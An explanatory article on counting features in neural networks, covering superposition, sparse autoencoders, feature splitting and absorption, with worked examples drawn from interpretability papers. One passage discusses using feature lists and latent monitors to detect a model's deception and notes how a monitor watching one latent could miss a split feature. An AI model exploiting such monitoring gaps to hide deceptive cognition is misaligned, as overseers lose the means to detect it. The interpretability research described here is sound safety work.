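# Counting Features in Neural Networks: Identity, Splitting and Sparse Autoencoders

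## What is being counted when researchers count features?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. They break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test that hypothesis against the network's behaviour. Most call these components "features". A feature might correspond to French text, to a curve in an image or to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The word has no settled definition, which matters when researchers try to count features.

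### Activation vectors and directions

A network processes its input in layers. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In a layer of 512 neurons, the vector has one number per neuron, so it is a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

Some neurons in image classifiers seem to detect a single property, such as a curve, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

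The usual alternative is to look at directions. A direction is a unit vector in the space of activation vectors, in effect a fixed pattern across all the neurons. To measure how far an activation vector points along a direction, one takes their dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The best-known evidence that directions can carry meaning comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". In this view, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

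Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions.

### Superposition

A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than that by using directions that are not all perpendicular. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them, using a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) to clean up the output. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones with perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent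 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

A smaller example shows why rarity helps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength *t*, the readings along the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no method can tell that input from an empty one. Features can therefore share space with little interference if they seldom occur together. Large layers also have a lot of space to share, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with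 the number of dimensions. It is less clear how far the toy results apply to real networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on perpendicular directions, rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but because the directions are perpendicular, each feature can still be recovered without interference from the other.

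Superposition makes features harder to tell apart by their directions. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, although the five features are unrelated. Elhage and colleagues warn that cosine similarity can mislead for this reason.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer holds more features than neurons, a method that returns at most one direction per neuron cannot find them all. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. Bricken and colleagues compute the activation of latent *i* on an activation vector *x* as

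$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big)$$

and rebuild the vector as

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The first line is the encoder. Its weights *e*ᵢ fix the latent's encoder direction, and the bias *b*ᵢ works as a threshold. The second line is the decoder, in which each latent adds its decoder direction *d*ᵢ, a unit vector, in proportion to its activation. The offset *b_d* is the same for all latents. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

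$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations, known as L1, times a weight λ that the researcher picks. Another measure of sparsity, L0, is the number of latents active on an input. Some later designs drop the L1 penalty and limit L0 directly.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and an SAE has four latents, with *b_d* at zero and every *b*ᵢ at −0.2. For a token from a French court ruling, the layer's activation vector is (5, 4).

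| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Value before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: French | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2: legal text | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 3: program code | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −5.2 | 0 |
| 4: poetry | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −4.2 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 0) + 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.68, 3.84). It misses the target by (0.32, 0.16), a squared error of 0.128. L0 is 2 and L1 is 6.6, so with λ = 1 the total is 6.728. With all biases at zero, the reconstruction would be perfect and the total would be 7. At this setting, the penalty therefore gives a lower total when the SAE slightly underestimates the strength of both properties.

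The table also shows why a latent needs two directions. A legal text in English has the activation vector (3, 4), which is exactly 5 times the decoder direction for legal text. This vector scores 3 along the decoder direction for French, which would be a strong false alarm. The encoder weights for French give 3 − 3 = 0, so the latent stays off. The encoder direction is used for detection and can tilt away from whatever would cause false alarms, while the decoder direction is what the latent contributes to the rebuilt vector. Two latents can therefore point the same way in their encoder directions but not in their decoder directions, or the reverse.

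### Why a latent is not yet a feature

Researchers use "feature" loosely. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses it as the technical name for a unit of the SAE, as Bricken and colleagues often do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer "latent" for dictionary entries, because "feature" already stands for several different ideas. The distinction matters for counting because a latent is a product of the SAE, and its correspondence to anything the network itself represents is a hypothesis.

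Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live. They also cite a warning in the release notes of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, that many latents probably overlap and that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features. Larger dictionaries also tend to replace one latent with several narrower ones, an effect known as feature splitting.

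There is a further gap. The SAE's training objective rewards a good copy of the activation vector and makes no reference to what later layers do with it. A latent could in principle pick up a regularity in the training text that the network ignores. Bricken and colleagues therefore used the downstream effect, meaning the change in later layers or in the output, as a separate check. They relied on three tools:

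- Logit weights estimate how much a latent's decoder direction raises or lowers the score (the logit) of each possible next token. One multiplies the direction by the weights that lie between it and the output.
- Ablation sets the latent's activation to zero, runs the rest of the network and records which predictions get worse.
- Steering adds a direction or holds a latent at a chosen value, usually a high one, and records how the output changes.

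Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that fires on Arabic script. Its logit weights favoured Arabic characters, and ablating it worsened the model's predictions of Arabic tokens. To test steering, they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value. They took the altered continuations as support for the view that the latent represents Arabic script.

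That is fairly good evidence that the direction does something in the network, but weaker evidence that it is a single whole feature, because an intervention can also succeed on half of a feature or a blend of two. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, from "some method can read this value from the activations" to "this account predicts behaviour that it was not fitted to". They treat the claim that a method has recovered the true directions as separate from claims about readability or causal effect.

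### Three senses of "feature"

A feature can mean a property of the input, such as being in French or containing a curve. Elhage and colleagues consider two versions of this definition and reject both. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, so it excludes any that a protein-folding network may have discovered but chemists have not.

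In another sense, a feature is a variable inside the network that its computation uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes among the things called features, and groups them together because researchers can intervene on all of them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use terms from philosophy for the two senses, calling the internal component the vehicle and the property it represents the content. They also doubt that a network has one correct decomposition rather than several that suit different purposes.

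Some definitions of a feature combine vehicle and content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. The paper adds that any structure found this way may be only one of many that a network has for the same concept. When one content has several vehicles, counting contents and counting vehicles give different totals.

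Elhage and colleagues tentatively settled on a third sense, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors appear repeatedly in capable vision networks, so "curve" qualifies. The definition includes features that no one understands yet, and it excludes "cat plus car" provided that large networks do not dedicate neurons to that combination. They concede that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because it refers to a network that may not exist. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still described a satisfactory formal definition as elusive.

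*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the field's vocabulary, gives an example of how far the counts can differ. A library holds books in three genres (fantasy, science fiction and historical fiction) and four languages (English, Hindi, French and Chinese). Counting the variables needed to describe a book gives two features, genre and language. Theories of superposition assume that features are usually absent, but every book has a language. Under these theories, the features are instead yes-or-no properties such as "is in Hindi", and there are seven of them. The twelve combinations of genre and language, such as Hindi fantasy, are also properties of the input. Under the third definition, the count could be two, seven, twelve or some other number, depending on which neurons a large enough network would learn.

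### One feature or two?

The same difficulty arises with real latents. Bricken and colleagues examined an Arabic-script latent, number 3450 in a dictionary of 4,096. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, so it is quite specific. But in their random samples it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script latent, number 3134, fired on those five. When an Arabic character takes up two tokens, latent 3399 fires on the first and latent 3450 fires on the second.

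These latents could be fragments of a single "Arabic script" feature that the SAE has broken up, or they could equally be separate features, one for the article and one for the opening piece of a character, that happen to occur in the same texts. The general question is whether two directions that respond to the same input are one feature or two.

What researchers count as a feature matters for a safety proposal by Elhage and colleagues, who want grounds for confidence that a model will never, for example, deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They suggest that identifying and listing all of a model's features would be a large step towards this, because researchers could then make claims about every basic unit of the computation and rule out certain kinds of circuit. In a network without superposition, the features line up with the neurons, so a list of the neurons would be a list of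 the features. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that when features must be extracted after training, it is no longer easy to know how many there are.

A list of features would need a rule for telling them apart. Without one, nobody can tell whether a newly found direction is a missing entry or a repeat of an old one, or when the list is complete. A wrong rule could also lead an inspector to miss a dangerous feature. If one entry covers two features, the inspector may clear both after seeing examples of only the harmless one. A dangerous feature split across ten entries may also be missed, because each entry may look too narrow to worry about.

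Monitoring, a more modest use, runs into the same problem. Bricken and colleagues say a good decomposition would allow monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature, and Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. The simplest such monitor watches one latent and raises an alarm when it fires. A monitor for Arabic script built on latent 3450 would miss the article "al-". For a latent associated with deception, a similar gap could be serious. The monitor needs the second latent as well if the two share a feature, but otherwise adding it may cause false alarms about something else.

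## Why do larger sparse autoencoders report more features?

The Arabic-script latents all come from one dictionary of 4,096, the second smallest in a series that Bricken and colleagues trained on the same network. They varied the dictionary size across the series but kept the weight on the sparsity penalty fixed.

Related latents formed clusters, and the clusters grew as the dictionary got larger. Bricken and colleagues called this growth feature splitting. They plotted the decoder directions from the three smallest dictionaries (512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents) on a single two-dimensional map, and latents that fire in similar contexts lay close together. The members of a cluster therefore have similar directions as well as similar contexts.

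### How one base64 latent became three

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data, such as an image attached to an email, as a string of letters, digits, "+" and "/". The dictionary of 512 latents has one for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 has three, which together seem to fire on the same tokens. The dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

The three latents all fire on base64 and predict plausible continuations such as "zf" or "Gp", so they looked at first like a fault in the SAE. But two of them divide the strings by type of character, with latent 2357 firing more on letters and latent 2364 more on digits. Their logit weights favour largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent's weights for further digits are much lower.

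Bricken and colleagues trace this exception to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the network receives it. The tokenizer joins two adjacent digits into one token. The string "Bq89mp" can become "Bq", "89", "mp", but never "Bq", "8", "9", "mp". Another digit token therefore never follows a single-digit token. A network that distinguishes digits from letters can use this to better predict the next token, even in a random string.

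The third latent, number 1544, followed no obvious rule. The clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated each latent most strongly. The top strings for latent 1544 contained stretches of ASCII text (ordinary letters, digits and punctuation), while none of the top strings for the other two did. The researchers had not expected the network to distinguish kinds of base64.

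The three latents have similar decoder directions. Their encoder directions are also similar but tilt further apart, which reduces false alarms.

The case for three features is fairly good, because the digit latent and the letter latent affect the output differently, and the difference is useful to the network. But "digit in base64" may still not be a basic unit. The network could have one direction for base64 and another for "this token is a digit", with the second making further digits less likely. Their sum would have the same effect on the output as the digit latent, and an SAE could store that sum as a single latent.

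### "The" in mathematical prose

The same thing happens to very common words. Latent 341 in the smallest dictionary fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the scores of generic mathematical words, such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". It also fires on words such as "special" and "this", which come before similar noun phrases.

Bricken and colleagues found more specialised versions in the 16,384-latent dictionary. One for machine learning supports "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology supports "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory supports "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". An even larger dictionary has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

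Bricken and colleagues traced how latents at one autoencoder size relate to latents at the next by comparing their activations. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations on the tokens where the first fires, then on the tokens where the second fires, and kept the higher value. They linked the pair if that value exceeded about 0.4. They chose this threshold to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing some detail of the splitting, so the number of links means little by itself.

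Latents at one dictionary size both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so the graph connecting them is not a tree. If it were, each narrow latent would belong to exactly one broad latent, and a small dictionary would give a coarser version of the same count. Because latents also merge, the boundaries between them can fall in different places in two dictionaries, and neither count is simply a subdivision of the other.

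Some methods of tracing latents cannot reveal merging. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of more than 420,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. They matched each latent in a larger SAE to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. This gives every latent in the larger SAE exactly one parent, even if the smaller SAE has no latent for its topic. Their main SAEs also allowed more active latents as they grew (16, 32 and 64 per abstract), so comparing them mixes the effect of size with the effect of sparsity.

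O'Neill and colleagues distinguish splitting from "feature families". A family is a set of latents within one SAE, with a broad "parent" that fires often and several narrower "children" that fire less often. A count of the latents in such an SAE therefore includes both topics and their subtopics.

### The "true features" conjecture

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary were unlimited in size. Many of these "true features" would form tight clusters with almost the same direction, because they have similar effects on the network's output. For example, a feature for full stops should predict a space and a capital letter. Features for full stops in different contexts would share most of that effect, so it would be natural for the network to give them similar directions. An SAE with too few latents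 would cover each cluster with a single, somewhat less specific latent.

The conjecture also explains some odd latents in small dictionaries, which fire strongly on a single token wherever it appears. One fires on the token "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". Such a feature would waste the layer's capacity, since the network can learn what usually follows a token without it. Larger dictionaries instead have many "P" latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the output. If the conjecture is right, the network already had these narrower features, and the small SAE combined them into one latent.

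This made the exact number of features seem less important. A researcher who picked the wrong dictionary size would still get a summary of the true features, at a coarser or finer resolution, and for a large model a summary might be more useful than the full list. But Bricken and colleagues also consider theories of superposition under which the "correct number of features" is not a well-posed question.

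The summary is reliable only if the broad latents fire wherever the narrow ones would, and they do not always do so. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, 2024) reports latents that seem to have a clear meaning but fail to fire on cases they should cover, and finds that changing the SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to fix this. Small dictionaries can also omit a subject altogether, as researchers found when they moved to much larger ones.

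### Dictionaries with millions of latents

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the medium-sized SAE and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also contain a group of latents about earthquakes, but no nearby latent in the smallest SAE seems related.

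The count therefore rises partly through splitting, where additional latents divide up a subject the smaller dictionary already covered, and partly because other latents represent something it missed. Sorting a whole dictionary this way requires another method, SAE stitching, in which latents from a larger SAE are inserted into a smaller one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues use this method to argue that SAEs do not find one definitive set of units.

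Dictionary size also overstates how many latents are in use. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, roughly 12 million compared with 1 million.

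A test with the boroughs of London suggests that the largest SAE was not running out of features to find, even though almost 22 million of its latents were dead. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in this SAE. To look for matching latents, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, had Claude write an explanation of each, and asked a human rater whether the concept was the most important part of any explanation. They expect that better training would reduce the number of dead latents.

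Whether a concept gets a latent depends heavily on how often it occurs in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The frequencies are approximate because they come from searches for the bare word, and a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

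A concept without a latent of its own may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could express with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Similarly, the boroughs may be missing from the list of latents but recoverable from combinations of them. This makes the list harder to use as an inventory, because it is unclear which concepts need their own latent and which the SAE expresses by combining several latents.

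Because a concept's frequency in the text affects whether it gets a feature, the number of features found also depends on the choice of text and the researchers' budget. A larger dictionary includes rarer concepts, and there is no obvious point at which these run out. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They have no estimate of the total and are not sure that "all the features" is the right way to think about it.

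In artificial data, the number of true features is known in advance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built such data for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. That figure may not hold for language models, but it shows that an SAE's latents can be a poor guide to the features even when a definite set of true features exists.

### One latent for every data point

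A comment under Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes what happens if the dictionary and the training data grow without limit. The SAE can then achieve both perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity, for example by giving each activation vector its own latent.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the four activation vectors in the training data are (5, 0), (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 5). An SAE with two latents, one along each neuron, can rebuild all four exactly. It uses both latents for (4, 3) and (3, 4), with activations of 4 and 3, so L1 is 7 for each of those vectors. L1 is 5 for each of the other two, so the average is 6.

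An SAE with four latents can do better. Its latent for (4, 3) has decoder direction (0.8, 0.6), encoder weights (20, 15) and a bias of −120.

| Activation vector | Value before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 100 − 120 = −20 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 125 − 120 = 5 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | 120 − 120 = 0 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 75 − 120 = −45 | 0 |

The latent fires only on its own vector, and 5 × (0.8, 0.6) gives back (4, 3). The other three latents work the same way, with encoder weights of (25, 0), (15, 20) and (0, 25) and the same bias. Reconstruction is still exact, but only one latent is active on each vector and the average L1 is 5. No exact reconstruction can have a lower L1, because unit vectors can only add up to a vector of length 5 if their activations total at least 5. The four-latent SAE therefore has a lower training loss than the two-latent SAE, although the data have only two dimensions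 and both reconstruct them exactly.

The larger SAE is a lookup table. Its size equals the number of training examples and doesn't measure how many features the network has. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than training examples. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors, about 61,000 for each latent in their largest dictionary. But in one of their larger dictionaries, they found latents that fire one after another along a stock phrase from software licences, "merchantability or fitness for a particular purpose". They think the network may have memorised the phrase, which is plausible because it appears in so many files. We would also expect latents this narrow if the SAE had begun to memorise its data.

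The conjecture of "true features" refers to the result of an unlimited dictionary, but under the usual training objective, that result could be a copy of the training data. Keeping the conjecture therefore requires some other reason for the dictionary to stop growing at the right size.

### Three explanations for splitting

**Finer real features.** Bricken and colleagues suspect that many of the narrow latents correspond to real features of the network, because such features would improve its predictions. In a one-layer model, the effects of different features on the logits approximately add up. Suppose the network had only a direction for "the" and a direction for physics. To make "Lagrangian" likely after "the" in a physics paper, it would have to raise the score of "Lagrangian" after every word in physics writing, or after "the" in writing on every subject. With a separate direction for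 "the" in physics writing, it could raise the score only there. They believe this happens to some extent, but concede that the L1 penalty may also push the SAE towards narrow latents.

On this view, the count should rise with dictionary size until every real feature has a latent, then level off, with any further latents dead or redundant. The count did not level off in their experiments, and larger dictionaries kept yielding more latents and rarer ones, even for a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. This doesn't refute the view, because the true number of features could be larger than any dictionary they tried.

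Till argues that splitting is more likely to be a product of the SAE, which learns latents for combinations of simpler features. In his example, the network has separate and nearly perpendicular directions for "the", mathematical prose, topology and abstract algebra. A small SAE may have a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, because that combination is common. A larger one has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in topology and "the" in abstract algebra. These latents point in similar directions because they share some of the same simpler features, so we need not suppose that the network packs its own features tightly together. The SAE learns combinations because it is trained to keep few latents active, and a combination lets it use one latent instead of two or three.

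The SAE should then have more latents than the network has features. A network with 100 directions for words and 100 for contexts has 200 features, but the SAE could learn up to 10,000 pairs, and more if it also stores the same pair in different proportions. The number of latents would stop rising only when the common combinations ran out. Till adds that frequent combinations can crowd out rare features, so some may be missing even from a dictionary large enough to hold every feature. Eleven latents for San Francisco and none for many London boroughs would fit this account, but they would also fit the first one, because an SAE of limited size loses little by ignoring a rare feature.

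*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) provides independent evidence that SAEs blend features. It reports that an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0 is too low, and that this is true of the L0 in most commonly used SAEs. This finding concerns the sparsity setting, not the dictionary size, so it shows that blending happens but not how much of the splitting it causes.

Till proposes testing this more directly by penalising the SAE for having latents with similar directions. If the network's own features are tightly packed, reconstruction should get much worse. A commenter on the essay tried this on a one-layer model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. This suggests that the extra latents are combinations of features, but it was a single quick experiment, and many latents still had a neighbour at a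 cosine similarity of about 0.3. The commenter also did not run the other half of Till's test, which checks whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for its parts.

*A list of 45 mech interp project ideas from Apollo Research*, a post by members of the AI safety organisation, suggests that the network may represent some properties as a continuous curve or surface, which the SAE divides into separate latents. If a network represented the year of an event as a position along a curve, a small SAE might have one latent per decade and a larger one might have one per year. Bricken and colleagues raise the same possibility and suggest that it might explain why some latents keep splitting. They note that some of these shapes have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features.

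The number of latents for such a property would keep rising as long as the dictionary and the data allowed, and no number would be the right one. Each latent would cover a narrower piece of the property, and neighbouring latents would differ less in direction.

Under all three explanations, the count should rise over the range of sizes that Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. tried. The explanations differ only on where it stops rising, and even that is hard to use as evidence. As the lookup table shows, the training objective can reward additional latents after every real feature has one, so the count might keep rising even if the first explanation were correct. Different explanations could also hold for different latents. The latents for base64 digits could be a combination, those for "the" in physics could be real features of the network, and a curve of years could be neither.

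## Does the sparsity penalty create or conceal features?

Till's explanation of splitting works only if an SAE can lower its training loss by learning latents for combinations of simpler features. A small example shows how large the reduction can be.

Suppose each picture shows one object that is red, green or blue and is a square, circle or triangle. The network represents the three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular unit directions, so the activation vector for a blue square is the "blue" direction plus the "square" direction. The offset *b_d* is zero here and in the examples below.

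A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape has six latents. On a blue square, two of them fire with an activation of 1, so L0 and L1 are both 2. An alternative dictionary has nine composed latents, one for each kind of object. A composed latent represents a combination that simpler latents could express. The directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular unit vectors, so their sum has length √2. The decoder direction for "blue square" is that sum divided by √2, so the latent must fire at √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild the vector. With encoder weights of 1.41 on both "blue" and "square" and a bias of −1.41, the latent stays off for every other object.

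| Object | Value before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 2.83 − 1.41 = 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Blue circle | 1.41 − 1.41 = 0 | 0 |
| Red square | 1.41 − 1.41 = 0 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0 − 1.41 = −1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all nine vectors exactly. The composed latents do so with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1.41, so the training loss is lower with nine latents than with six, although the network has only six directions. The composed dictionary is another lookup table, with one entry for each possible input. It is harder to recognise as one because every entry has a sensible name, and the blue-square latent activates only on pictures of blue squares.

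With two colours and two shapes, both dictionaries have four latents, so composition doesn't need more latents. With ten of each, the simple dictionary has 20 latents and the composed one has 100. An SAE of intermediate size can mix the two. If we add a blue-square latent to the six simple ones, the average L1 falls from 2 to 1.93, provided that the "blue" and "square" latents turn off on blue squares. This makes those two latents less reliable, because each now misses blue squares.

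### Several colours and shapes at once

Composed latents are not always the sparser choice. Suppose a picture contains *k* colours and *k* shapes, and the activation vector is the sum of all 2*k* directions. The simple dictionary activates 2*k* latents. A composed latent fires whenever both of its parts are present, so the composed dictionary activates *k*² latents, one for each colour-shape pair. The simple dictionary therefore has the lower L0 when *k* is at least 3.

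| Colours and shapes present | Simple L0 | Composed L0 | Simple L1 | Composed L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 3 of each | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4.24 |
| 4 of each | 8 | 16 | 8 | 5.66 |

L1 has no such crossover. Each composed latent needs to fire at only 1.41/*k*, because *k* of them contribute to rebuilding each colour. The activations add up to 1.41*k*. But this works only if the number of colours and shapes stays the same. Latents tuned to three of each would rebuild a lone blue square at a third of its proper strength.

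Which dictionary is sparser therefore depends on what the pictures contain and how we measure sparsity. Whichever dictionary is sparser, later layers could respond to colour and shape separately or to blue squares as a unit. We cannot determine which they do from an SAE trained only to reconstruct one layer's activations sparsely.

For some purposes, the difference does not matter. The three composed latents for blue objects together cover every blue object, so a researcher could add up their effects to find the effect of "blue".

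### Absorption

When one feature implies another, an SAE can get the same reduction in the sparsity penalty without extra latents. Suppose a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific one, "is the word *short*", again have perpendicular unit directions. The specific feature never occurs without the general one.

| Word | Separate latents (general, specific) | After absorption (general, specific) |
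|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

After absorption, the specific latent's decoder direction combines "starts with S" and "short", so it reconstructs both parts by itself. The general latent has an encoder weight of −1 on "short", which turns it off for that word. Reconstruction is still exact, but L0 on "short" falls from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to 1.41.

Chanin and five co-authors, who named this effect feature absorption, proved that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If decoder directions have length 1, the L1 on "short" is

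$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which is 2 at δ = 0, about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. (Their proof allows longer decoder vectors, with which L1 falls all the way to 1.) Since every small step lowers the loss, ordinary gradual training can arrive at full absorption.

Blending reduces the L1 more when the specific feature is stronger. If "short" has a strength of 8 and "starts with S" a strength of 1, separate latents give an L1 of 9, while a single blended latent gives √65, or about 8.06. The reduction of 0.94 is almost all of the 1 that the general "starts with S" latent contributes.

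To test whether training produces this result, Chanin's team built artificial data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The team then made a single change, so that a feature present in 5% of the data occurred only alongside another present in 25%. The general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder became a blend of the two features. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits L0 directly, so it doesn't depend on the L1 penalty.

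This can happen even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. When the general feature was present in only 95% of the specific feature's occurrences, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. When the general feature's strength varied, the latent fired at only 0.22 with both features at full strength and turned off when the general feature dropped to 0.75.

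### First letters as a test

Testing for absorption in a language model requires a property whose correct labels are known. Chanin's team chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, a few worked examples and then a new word, and the model was good at naming the new word's first letter.

For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples, and kept 20% of the words for testing. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. They compared latents with probes using the F1 score, which combines precision (how often a detector is right when it fires) with recall (the share of true cases it catches) and has a maximum of 1.

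No SAE matched the probes. The letter latents had high precision but missed many words at low L0, while at high L0 they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best setting also varied by letter, and the researchers caution against treating these figures as an optimal L0.

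Latent 6510 in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

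To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers ablated latent 1085 and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. The effect was far larger than for any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the missing part of "starts with S" was inside the "short" latent. We would also expect the low cosine similarity if the specific feature is much stronger than the general one. With strengths of 8 and 1, as in the calculation above, the similarity would be 0.12.

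Absorption differs from ordinary splitting, in which several latents divide a property between them but together still cover it. In one SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect splitting, Chanin's team used *k*-sparse probes, which classify words using only the *k* most useful latents. They raised *k* one at a time and counted a split whenever the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent added about 0.08 and later ones less than 0.01 each. For N, one latent did nearly as well as several.

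This test counts features relative to a label that a person chose. If the label had been "starts with a capital L", latent 7657 alone might have been enough, and the test would have found no split. The test shows that two latents cover parts of one human concept, but not that they are parts of one feature of the network.

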